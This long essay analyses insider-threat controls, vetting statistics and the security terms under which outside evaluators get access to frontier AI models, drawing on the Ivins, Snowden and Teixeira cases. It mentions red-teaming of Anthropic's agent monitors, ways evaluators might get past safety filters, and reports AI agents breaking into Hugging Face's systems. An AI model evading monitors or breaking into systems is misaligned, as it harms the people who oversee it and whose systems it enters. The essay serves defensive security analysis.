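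The evidence for deterrence is only indirect. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the science behind lie detector tests, says that polygraph screening probably discourages some violations and some risky applicants because people believe it works. The same is probably true of background checks. Nobody knows how large the effect is.

Selection also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. According to Bunn and Sagan, 97 per cent of the insiders in the computer sabotage study had worried a supervisor or colleague before they acted. The study began with saboteurs, so it does not show how many employees worried a colleague and sabotaged nothing. Without that number, we cannot judge how well such worries predict sabotage. Angry emails are a similar case, since many administrators have sent one and most of them have not stolen any files.

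The three cases include no monitoring successes for a similar reason. If an alarm had stopped Snowden on his first evening, hardly anyone would know his name. Bunn and Sagan mention a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility who tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1998. The public learned of it because Russia's security service claimed credit for stopping them. Other agencies may prefer to keep such successes quiet, so the three cases show that monitoring can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it works.

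### A screen that catches most offenders

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 10 of them would misuse it. A screen catches 80 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. These figures are invented, and the screen is probably better than any that exists.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would misuse access | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Would not | 999 | 8,991 | 9,990 |
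| Total | 1,007 | 8,993 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,007 people flagged, eight, or less than 1 per cent, are offenders. The screen isn't especially inaccurate, but loyal people outnumber offenders by 999 to one, so a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than a high detection rate among offenders produces correct ones. The share of a population that has the trait in question, here one in 1,000, is called the base rate.

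An employer who rejects everyone flagged loses 999 good people to keep out eight bad ones. That might be justified for a few jobs with access to a deadly germ. It would be hard to justify across a whole workforce, and harder still if most of the people flagged had sought psychiatric help.

The screen reduces the share of offenders from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,500 among those who pass. Whether that is safe enough depends heavily on how many people receive access. If each person independently has the same chance *p* of being an offender, the chance of at least one offender among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For people who passed, *p* is 2 divided by 8,993, or about 0.022 per cent.

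| People with access | Chance of at least one offender, no screen | Chance of at least one offender, after the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 10.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 67.1% |

With 50 people, screening reduces a modest risk of having an offender to a small one. With 500, the remaining risk is roughly one in ten, and with 5,000 there is more likely than not to be at least one offender. An organisation that grows from 50 trusted people to 500 therefore takes on nearly ten times the risk, even if everyone passes the same vetting.

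However, people are not fully independent, since insiders sometimes recruit each other. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10 per cent of crimes involved more than one insider. If offenders tend to cluster, a group of a given size is somewhat less likely to contain any, but more likely to contain two who can cover for each other.

The example also treats misuse as a trait that people already have when they apply. Bunn and Sagan found that in many cases there was no sign of trouble until long after the person was hired. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had worked there for years and was trusted. Criminals can also force honest people to help. In 2004, robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast after seizing the families of two managers they needed to open the vault. Prosecutors later accused one manager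 of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

If five of the ten offenders in the example became a risk only after they got access, screening before access could catch about four of the other five. It would flag the later offenders only by chance, at the same 10 per cent rate as non-offenders.

The true base rate may also be much lower than one in 1,000. If it were one in 100,000, a screen of the same quality applied to a million people would flag eight offenders and 99,999 others, so a flagged person would be far less likely to be an offender.

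Testing the flagged people a second time would reduce false alarms. If the second test were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 100 loyal people and six offenders among the 1,007 would fail again, so roughly one in 17 of those still under suspicion would be an offender. But the two tests together would catch only six of the original ten offenders. Real tests also often make the same mistakes, because a troubled but harmless person may look alarming on both.

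### The polygraph calculation

The National Research Council did a similar calculation for lie detector tests, also with 10,000 employees and 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and worked out the results for two settings of the machine.

| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
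| Cautious | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the sensitive setting, about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. At the cautious setting, the figure rises to about one in 20, but most of the spies pass. Changing the setting can't remove this trade-off, so an agency needs a more accurate test or better follow-up.

An overall accuracy figure can also be misleading. The cautious setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly, but an agency that passed everyone would be right 99.9 per cent of the time without catching anybody.

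The Council made these assumptions favourable to the polygraph. It based its view of accuracy on 57 studies of specific incidents, usually mock crimes in which the examiner knew what to ask about. Screening involves vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets, and the Council thought it was almost certainly less accurate. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002), a plain-language account of the same work, adds that the example assumes no spy tries to beat the test. It calls the polygraph too "blunt" an instrument to protect national security.

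Bunn and Sagan point out that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraph tests while he was working for Moscow. Snowden passed tests too, though his early result may have been correct, because he may have had nothing to hide in 2005. The Council made the related point that testing job applicants means using their answers about past conduct to predict future conduct of a different kind.

The Council wanted any agency that used polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for punishment. Doctors use imperfect screening tests this way, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate test, and the Council found no such test to follow the polygraph. It thought that combining different kinds of checks ought to improve results, but found no serious research on whether it does.

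It also warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other precautions. Any vetting carries this danger. The colleagues who gave Snowden their login details knew he held a top secret clearance, which may have made his request seem safer than it was.

### Does continuous vetting find problems sooner?

Continuous vetting seems to find records sooner than periodic reinvestigations did. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) includes a Defense Department estimate that potentially damaging information now arrives on average three years earlier for people with top secret clearances and seven years earlier for those with secret clearances.

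These are the department's own figures, and the Council does not explain how the department reached them. Some improvement is expected simply because periodic reviews are years apart. If arrests are equally likely on any day, the average wait from an arrest to the next review is two and a half years on a five-year cycle and five years on a ten-year cycle. The reported gains are larger, perhaps because many of the old reviews ran late. An automatic check of arrest records would produce most of this improvement even if it never detected anyone who planned to leak.

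In 2021, when the Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting, William Lietzau, then head of DCSA, gave an early example of its benefit. An alert had identified an employee wanted on a warrant for attempted murder, five and a half years before the employee's next scheduled review, according to Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). But this is a single case that an official chose to mention, so it is weak evidence of what a typical alert contains.

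The number of alerts is easier to measure than their value. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article by Jones on a job site for people with clearances, cites government figures showing that in the last quarter of 2025 there were about 1.13 new alerts requiring review per hundred people enrolled. At that rate, the invented population of 10,000 would produce 113 alerts in three months. Even if all ten offenders each set one off in the same quarter, they would account for less than a tenth of the total. An alert means only that somebody should look at new information, and most of what such checks find is likely to be debt, drunk driving and similar trouble.

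Finding a record early also helps only if someone follows it up. From April to June 2026, the backlog of continuous vetting alerts awaiting investigation tripled from about 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that DCSA also had trouble reaching some of the people whose records had triggered alerts. The Council says the system still turns up useful, previously unreported information, which is probably true, but it has not published how many alerts led to a lost clearance or how many involved people who later misused their access.

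Without those numbers, we can't say how many insiders continuous vetting has stopped. Biometric Update could not establish whether continuous vetting had flagged any of the ten people in its count of espionage cases. Teixeira got his top secret clearance in 2021, the year the Defense Department finished enrolling its clearance holders in continuous vetting, so the automated checks were presumably running on him throughout the 14 months he misused his access. He was not arrested during that time, and the published case mentions no debts or other records that the checks could have found.

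## Controls on researchers' access to AI models, tested against the three cases

Vetting will miss some people who later misuse their access, so an AI developer also has to limit what trusted people can do. In May 2026, RUSI published a framework of such limits for outside evaluators, drawn up by Hurel and colleagues. Laboratories and intelligence agencies have used versions of most of these controls for years, so we can ask whether each one would have stopped Ivins (if he was the mailer), Snowden or Teixeira.

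### The RUSI framework

The framework draws on three online workshops in late 2025 and the views of 39 experts, some of whom worked for AI developers. Google supported the project and has an interest in the rules because outsiders want to test its models. However, Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and say their views are not necessarily Google's.

They name seven risks and treat an eighth item, weaponisation, as a possible result of the others. They rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. They count six types of access in their summary and seven in their chapters, and the finished matrix has eight rows. The ratings for four of those rows follow, with a dash where they saw no link.

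| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Modifying its internals | Access to the machines it runs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: getting a working copy | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction: learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – | Low |
| Model manipulation: altering the model so that it misbehaves | – | – | High | Medium |
| Safety bypass: getting past refusals and filters | High | Medium | High | Low |
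| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credential compromise: misuse of a stolen login | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access persistence: access that outlasts the work | Medium | – | High | High |
| Weaponisation: use of the model to cause real harm | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |

A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. It does not mean that the harm is likely. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative.

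Reading a model's internals is rated high for theft because the category includes reading the weights themselves. A researcher who studies activations through an interface and never accesses the weights file falls in the same category but has far less opportunity to steal the model.

The safeguards are technical, procedural or contractual. Developers alone are responsible for the technical ones, such as sealed computing environments and logins that expire. They share responsibility for the others with evaluators, including staff screening, security training and agreements to report breaches, except for the procedural protection against capability reconstruction, which developers handle alone. Sharing responsibility is reasonable because an evaluator knows its own staff best, but it can leave a job undone. Before the Fort Hood shooting, two FBI-led teams each thought the other was following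 Hasan's messages.

The list of safeguards also has no entry for model manipulation, even though Hurel and colleagues consider modifying a model's internals the riskiest type of access. The closest safeguard, listed under safety bypass, is confining fine-tuning to a separate test environment.

### Remote queries

The most restrictive arrangement is black-box access over the internet. It is enough for many tests of dangerous capabilities, for attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and for experiments on whether a model helps a novice do something harmful. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and stored logs, provided the same assurance.

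Someone who can only query a model cannot copy its weights, but they can train another model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation requires a large number of queries, so the developer can limit that number and review the pattern of queries.

The equivalent for Ivins would have been a central team that kept the spores, ran his animal tests and sent him the results. That would have kept the flask of spores away from him, but someone else would have had to look after it.

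Query interfaces would not have affected Snowden, because they restrict a system's users and he helped run the system. Teixeira was in effect already a remote user. He read the reports on other agencies' websites, and being able to read them was enough for him to leak them. An AI model presents the same problem when its answers are themselves dangerous, as Mythos's could be.

### Analysis inside the developer's systems

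Researchers who need to see inside a model can run their analysis on the developer's machines and take away only the results. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that most uses of the weights do not require free access to the whole file. A developer can therefore place an interface in front of it that resists copying. Hurel and colleagues suggest adding work environments with no means of export and secure enclaves, which are parts of a processor that seal off their contents from the rest of the machine.

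A well-designed interface of this kind permits nearly all white-box research. Fine-tuning and other changes to the model persist after the session and affect everyone who later uses that copy, so the researcher should work on a separate copy that never goes into public use.

The developer has to build and maintain all this, and the interface may lack a function that a researcher with a new method needs. The developer can often add that function without releasing the file.

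The NSA was moving towards this arrangement when Snowden worked in Hawaii, but his office allowed hybrid machines as well as true thin clients, which store nothing. His known method would have failed if the office had allowed only true thin clients. The lesson for AI developers is to make few exceptions and to have someone other than the requester decide whether they are needed.

Teixeira's network also kept its files on central servers, but he could print them. An interface protects the material only if it controls every form of output. Ivins's case is harder to compare, because he already did his research inside the institute and that research required him to handle the spores.

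### A secured room

Some work may need more direct access to the weights than an interface allows, such as checking that the interface reports the model's internals correctly. The developer can then bring the researcher to a room with isolated computers, no personal phones or laptops, and searches at the door. Almost any research is possible there in principle, but the researcher has to travel, cannot use their usual tools, and may wait days for someone to approve a piece of software.

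All three men worked in places with controlled entry. Walls and card readers keep strangers out, and these men were not strangers.

Searching people as they leave is more promising. Regular bag searches might well have caught Teixeira, who carried printed pages out over many months. They might have caught Snowden too, though officials have blacked out part of the account of how he removed his files. A guard could not realistically find a drop of anthrax culture. A storage device that can hold a frontier model's weights is also small, so the room's computers should be unable to write to one.

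Anthropic has been testing how far it could isolate its own research. *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, describes a plan from February 2026 for a small "mock secure research environment" with isolated networks and matching physical security. By May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, and that it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It had spent little of the effort on physical security, and it did not publish how much productivity was lost.

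### Two-person approval for copying

Under the two-person rule, nobody can copy the weights out of their protected store unless a second authorised person checks the request and approves it with their own login. The rule affects only research that needs a copy, which can still go ahead after a delay and with a record of who approved the copy.

The rule suits model weights better than the NSA's files. Snowden's job involved moving large numbers of files, so an approver would have faced many routine requests and might soon have stopped reading them. A developer has much less reason to let a full copy of its best model leave the building. If such requests are rare, the approver has time to ask why the researcher needs a copy and whether access through the interface would be enough.

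Applying the rule to removable media would have been one of the best defences against Snowden, provided the second person checked what was in the folder. Applying it to printing would probably have prevented the photographs that made Teixeira's leak spread, because a colleague on the night shift would have had to approve many pages about Ukraine for a man whose job was maintaining cables. It would not have prevented his earlier leaks, in which he typed out passages from what he had read.

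A rule about withdrawals from the flask would have done little to stop Ivins, because he could have taken a drop without telling anyone. Software can block the copying of a file until a second person approves, but a cold room has no equivalent block on opening a flask. The rule for spores therefore has to require a second person to be present, as was the practice at Battelle. That requirement would also have made the powder harder to produce.

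Hurel and colleagues do not list two-person approval among their safeguards. Their closest safeguard is approval based on need to know, which one official could give alone.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are unusually large for secrets, and RAND expected them to keep growing. A developer can exploit this by limiting how fast data may leave the systems that hold them. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing the number of bits by the permitted rate gives the time needed to send the file. The last column gives the time for a one-megabyte description of a training method, about 500 pages of plain text.

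| Permitted rate (bits per second) | Weights, 1 terabyte | Written description, 1 megabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 2.2 hours | 0.008 seconds |
| 10 megabits | 9.3 days | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 megabit | 93 days | 8 seconds |

At the fastest rate, a thief could finish the transfer in one evening. At the slowest, it would take 93 days, giving security staff many chances to notice it. However, the limit only slows the theft. Google's software recorded Ding's uploads for about a year before anyone looked at them closely, so a 93-day transfer would also have finished unnoticed.

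The limit has to apply to total outgoing traffic. That can be awkward for a company that serves millions of customers, because the answers it sends them also count toward the limit. An outside evaluator can work in a separate environment with a much lower limit.

One megabit per second still permits 10.8 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for charts, test scores and written results but little for raw activations. If a model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte values for every word fragment, a day's allowance would cover the activations for only 5,400 word fragments, or about 4,000 words of text. Researchers would have to analyse the activations on the developer's machines and export the findings, which they can usually do.

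No workable limit on outgoing data would stop the written description, because the file leaves in eight seconds and a person can also memorise the important parts. RAND noted that a model's architecture is small enough to leave in an engineer's head, and that far more people need to know it. A limit on outgoing data therefore protects weights much better than written secrets. Protecting written secrets means restricting who sees the documents. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as high for capability reconstruction, because the methods and data pipelines behind a model amount to a blueprint for it. An evaluator who studies activations but never receives the training recipe may be less of a threat to the company's trade secrets than one who receives the recipe but never studies activations.

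None of the three men needed to take anything as large as a set of model weights. A drop from Ivins's flask was enough to grow more spores, and Teixeira's pages would have fit within any reasonable limit. A cap on copying to discs and drives could have greatly reduced the number of files Snowden took, but the court order behind the first newspaper story was only a few pages long. A thief needs nearly all of a model's weights and can't regrow them from a small sample, so limiting how much data can be copied out should work better for AI than similar limits would have worked in these cases.

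### Independently reviewed logs

A log records who opened what and when, and it should be reviewed by someone who neither works with the researcher nor administers the system. Logging does not restrict what the researcher can do, but it lets the developer see an evaluator's test questions, which the developer could use to train the next model to pass. An evaluator can reasonably ask that the reviewer not share the questions with the teams that train the model.

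This control would most clearly have caught Teixeira, because by September 2022 the records already showed months of reading unrelated to his job. A reviewer would not have needed to judge his character or motive.

Log review might have caught Snowden, but with more difficulty. The volume of his copying looked normal for an administrator, so the reviewer would have needed to notice that he was searching colleagues' personal drives. The logs would also have had to be kept where he couldn't access them.

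In the Ivins case, a monthly review of door records would have come too late to stop the first letters, but it might have prevented the second batch. A reviewer who read the September records on 1 October would have had five days before the second mailing window opened. The reviewer would still have had to doubt a senior scientist's explanation and suspend him almost at once, which seems unlikely.

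Anthropic aims to have comprehensive central records of its critical development work by 1 January 2027. It wants to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, among whom it counts its own AI systems. Automated reading could solve the problem Google had when its software collected trillions of data points and people read few of them. It could also produce many false alarms, and Anthropic has published no figures on how well it works.

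### Named accounts and expiry dates

Logs are of little use if several people share a login. Each researcher should have an account in their own name, secured by a second proof of identity, such as a physical key. Hurel and colleagues also want evaluators to undergo a security assessment before they receive access. Researchers can still do the same research under these measures, and logging in takes only a few seconds longer.

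A physical key would have made the passwords of Snowden's colleagues much less useful to him, unless they had also lent him their keys. He could still have used his own privileges to search other people's drives. Teixeira and Ivins used their own accounts and key cards, so tying access to named people did not stop them, though it later helped investigators reconstruct what they had done. In the Mythos case, a second proof of identity might have made it harder for a contractor's worker to share access with friends, depending on how the worker shared it.

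Expiry dates suit outside evaluators particularly well because their projects are short. If a test is scheduled for 20 working days, the account can close automatically on the last day, and a researcher who needs longer can ask for an extension. Hurel and colleagues say the developer should handle automatic closure and both sides should look for forgotten accounts. Their example of lingering access fits poorly because it concerns a folder that an Anthropic contractor had left open to anyone.

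If Snowden's access had expired when he left his job, he could not have returned to his old desk after he joined Booz Allen, but by then he had been copying files for eight months. Ivins and Teixeira held the same jobs throughout, and their employers would presumably have renewed their access.

Expiry of access also has no effect on copies already outside the developer's systems. If Meta had closed every researcher's account on the day LLaMA leaked, the model would still have been on thousands of computers. Hurel and colleagues class that leak as accidental exposure, although nobody has identified the person who posted the link or shown that posting it was a mistake.

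### RAND's security levels

Developers often describe their protections in terms of "security levels", which come from the RAND report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, among them 14 staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They grouped attackers into five classes by skill and resources, listed the known ways of stealing weights, and asked the experts which class could carry out each one. From this they built five levels of security, each intended to withstand a stronger class of attacker:

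| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them can skip training, the most expensive part of building a model. It cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand word fragments.

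The levels have since become a common reference. Google DeepMind used them in its 2025 safety framework to describe how well it should protect models depending on how dangerous they are, and Anthropic has cited them in its policies. Hurel and colleagues then asked how to protect a model when the developer deliberately lets outsiders work on it, a question RAND left aside.

RAND's levels are an imperfect measure because they rest mainly on expert opinion and on past attacks against other kinds of computer systems. RAND says its experts sometimes disagreed sharply. A company can also cite a level as a goal without showing that it has reached it.

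### What Anthropic promised about its own staff

Outside evaluators work within limits that the developer's employees set up and maintain. If one of those employees can take the weights, strict rules for evaluators protect only part of the system.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required its most capable models to meet a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and does not correspond exactly to RAND's SL3. It required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it had to consider included employees, but a footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who had standing access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process the weights.

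This definition depends on a person's access, not their skill. Teixeira needed only a login, a printer and a phone, but with equivalent access at Anthropic he would have counted as a sophisticated insider, as would Ivins and Snowden. The standard therefore did not require Anthropic to protect the weights from insiders like these three.

The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". The wording changed little, but the importance of the change depends on how many employees could access those systems or request access, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

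Anthropic's reason for excluding the strongest outside attackers from the standard also does not apply to insiders. The company expected tests to confirm that a stolen model would add little to what a well-funded state programme could already do. But an employee who posted the weights online, as someone did with LLaMA, would make them available to everybody, including people the model could help a great deal.

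The change has some merit. A company has to give some engineers access to the systems that run its models, and protecting against all of them is much harder than protecting against an outsider. If Anthropic could not yet do it, admitting this was better than keeping a promise it could not meet. The insiders left out of the standard also still faced some controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced later that month that the company was applying the standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said at the time that its controls included two-party approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. Both would restrict employees as well as hackers.

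The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The strongest language about insiders is in the recommendations. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate most AI research, even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require restrictions on everyone up to the chief executive, and security against outside thieves roughly equal to RAND's SL4.

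Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That argument is much stronger for pausing a model's development than for placing controls on employees. Two-person approval and independent log reviews cost money and slow people down, but a company can adopt them without waiting for its competitors.

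The company's own plan for that stage includes the central records and the research on isolated systems. These are public goals that it can change, though it publishes any changes. About once a year it hires an outside body to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That review does not cover results, so the company could pass it without anyone testing whether an employee could steal the weights.

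## Do the cases argue against deep access for outside researchers?

Officials had thought it safe to give Ivins, Snowden and Teixeira their access, and Ivins had worked at the same laboratory for two decades before the anthrax letters. An AI company might reasonably wonder why it should let researchers it barely knows study the internals of its models. The cases support strict limits on copying weights, but they are much weaker evidence against letting outsiders study a model closely on the company's own machines.

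### Arguments for restriction

Vetting failed in these cases even though colleagues had watched the men for months or years. A company may know an outside evaluator for only a few weeks, but longer acquaintance helped little here. Ivins's former supervisor saw no danger in him, and members of Teixeira's unit withheld what they knew. Controls that apply equally to strangers and old colleagues, such as two-person approval for copying, do not depend on anyone's judgement of character.

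Evaluation teams are also small. At the invented rate of one offender per 1,000 people, a team of six has about a 0.6 per cent chance of including one, while a staff of 5,000 almost certainly includes one.

All three men were employees or contractors with standing access, not outside reviewers, so their cases bear at least as directly on a developer's own staff. Snowden's position was closest to that of an evaluator working in a developer's offices, because he worked at the NSA but Dell paid him. Dell may never have told the NSA that the CIA had turned him down. An AI company that hosts evaluators should therefore ask their employer to share such information and to report at once when one of them leaves.

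A better argument for restriction is that nobody can take back weights once they have been copied, as the LLaMA leak showed. This is a good reason not to give researchers copies, but they can still study a model's internals through an interface.

Researchers who never hold a model's weights can still learn sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal details of its architecture. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and studies its safety filters learns how to get past them. An evaluator with a version that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack. Someone who reviews several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

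The companies worry about this last risk. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express in October 2026, they discussed having employees watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. But employees also take knowledge to rivals, and there are far more employees than evaluators. Having a colleague present could also discourage staff from speaking frankly to an evaluator.

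Every organisation that joins a test brings its own people and computer systems. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that it had had two security incidents that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, though that is its own judgement. METR (2026) said that its safeguards included regular advice from outside security experts and tests of its defences at least once a year.

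Evaluators who work in the developer's offices on its hardware avoid much of this risk, because the sensitive material does not have to reach their own organisation's systems. They can also find weaknesses that the developer has missed. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found new flaws in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

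### What queries alone cannot show

Stephen Casper and others argued in 2024 that querying a model is not enough to audit it. Charnock, Casper and others updated the argument in January 2026. They distinguish false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous ability, from false positives, in which evaluators overestimate one. Deeper access can reduce false negatives, and they cite research in which access to a model's internal state made attempts to break its safeguards more effective. More time and background information help with false positives, because evaluators can repeat a test with a surprising result and find out what went wrong.

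Deeper access also helps outsiders check a company's claims. A low score on a test of hacking ability is more reassuring if evaluators can confirm that the company first fine-tuned the model to bring out hidden skills. If evaluators keep access to the version they tested after the company replaces it, other researchers can repeat the experiment, and the company will find it harder to publish only its most flattering results.

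Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, argues that such a test could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's AI agents to break into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, because it arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which no one can examine by questioning the model. Apollo does this kind of outside testing and would benefit if companies allowed more of it, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

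These arguments support several kinds of access, some of which have little to do with a model's internals. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by two METR staff and a third researcher. They had only six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. More people and time would probably have helped them more than access to the model's activations.

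Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice undertake to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, along with enough information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, that can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but the code does not specify what each requires. They match the three phrases to their levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their unofficial reading, black-box access alone could satisfy the code for a minor update. Outsiders can therefore cite the code when they ask for deeper access to a much more capable model, but a company has plenty of room to argue that less is appropriate.

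### The September pledges and the agreements that followed

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, and OpenAI later endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 22 September the company set out principles for such work, including time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

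The companies offered less generous terms at first. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Later that month Anthropic announced an agreement with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the agreement. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the three arrangements whose public terms are most detailed. The details for OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded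 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Relevant code, data and training results; queries to unfinished versions of models | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; selected tests and records |
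| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic, but it can require narrowly defined redactions | Own conclusions, but OpenAI may ask to remove supporting evidence | Own conclusions, subject to redactions; no results on internal-only models |

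METR's staff at Anthropic presumably do not have the model weights, because the architecture is off limits to them and anyone with the weights could work out much of it.

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first project, on misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), would be narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

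In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but agreed that it did not meet the pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. Those commitments are less demanding than the standard Altman set.

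Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to what Amodei proposed, but they are the most generous of three tiers the company is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after that review.

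The companies also choose their own examiners, which matters more when the two have financial ties. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. But the first evaluator Anthropic chose was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together, so Faculty would be judging a major business partner of its owner.

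### The costs of clearance-style vetting

A developer worried about insiders might want to vet evaluators as thoroughly as the government vets applicants for security clearances. That would shut out many of the people best able to do the work.

American clearances are normally open only to citizens. The Charnock paper has five authors, four of whom gave addresses at institutions in Britain or Belgium, and the British government's AI Security Institute was one of the outside bodies that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. A citizenship rule would make much of this work impossible. It also would not have stopped Ivins, Snowden or Teixeira, who were all Americans.

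Supporters of a nationality rule could cite Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen whom the rule would have kept out of Google. A foreign government can pressure people who have relatives in its country, so a company has good reason to ask evaluators about such ties. But it can ask each evaluator without banning everyone from a country, and it can restrict copying by all evaluators.

Medical checks would be even harder to justify. Ivins could work alone with live anthrax, while an evaluator on a monitored interface has much less opportunity to do irreversible harm. A company that demanded psychiatric records would also hold sensitive information about people whose job is to criticise it, and might discourage some of them from seeking treatment.

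An independent body could do the checks and tell the company only whether each person had passed. The company would then know little about any doubts the checks had raised, just as Teixeira's unit knew little about the doubts about him. That seems an acceptable tradeoff for privacy when evaluators have short projects and can't copy the weights.

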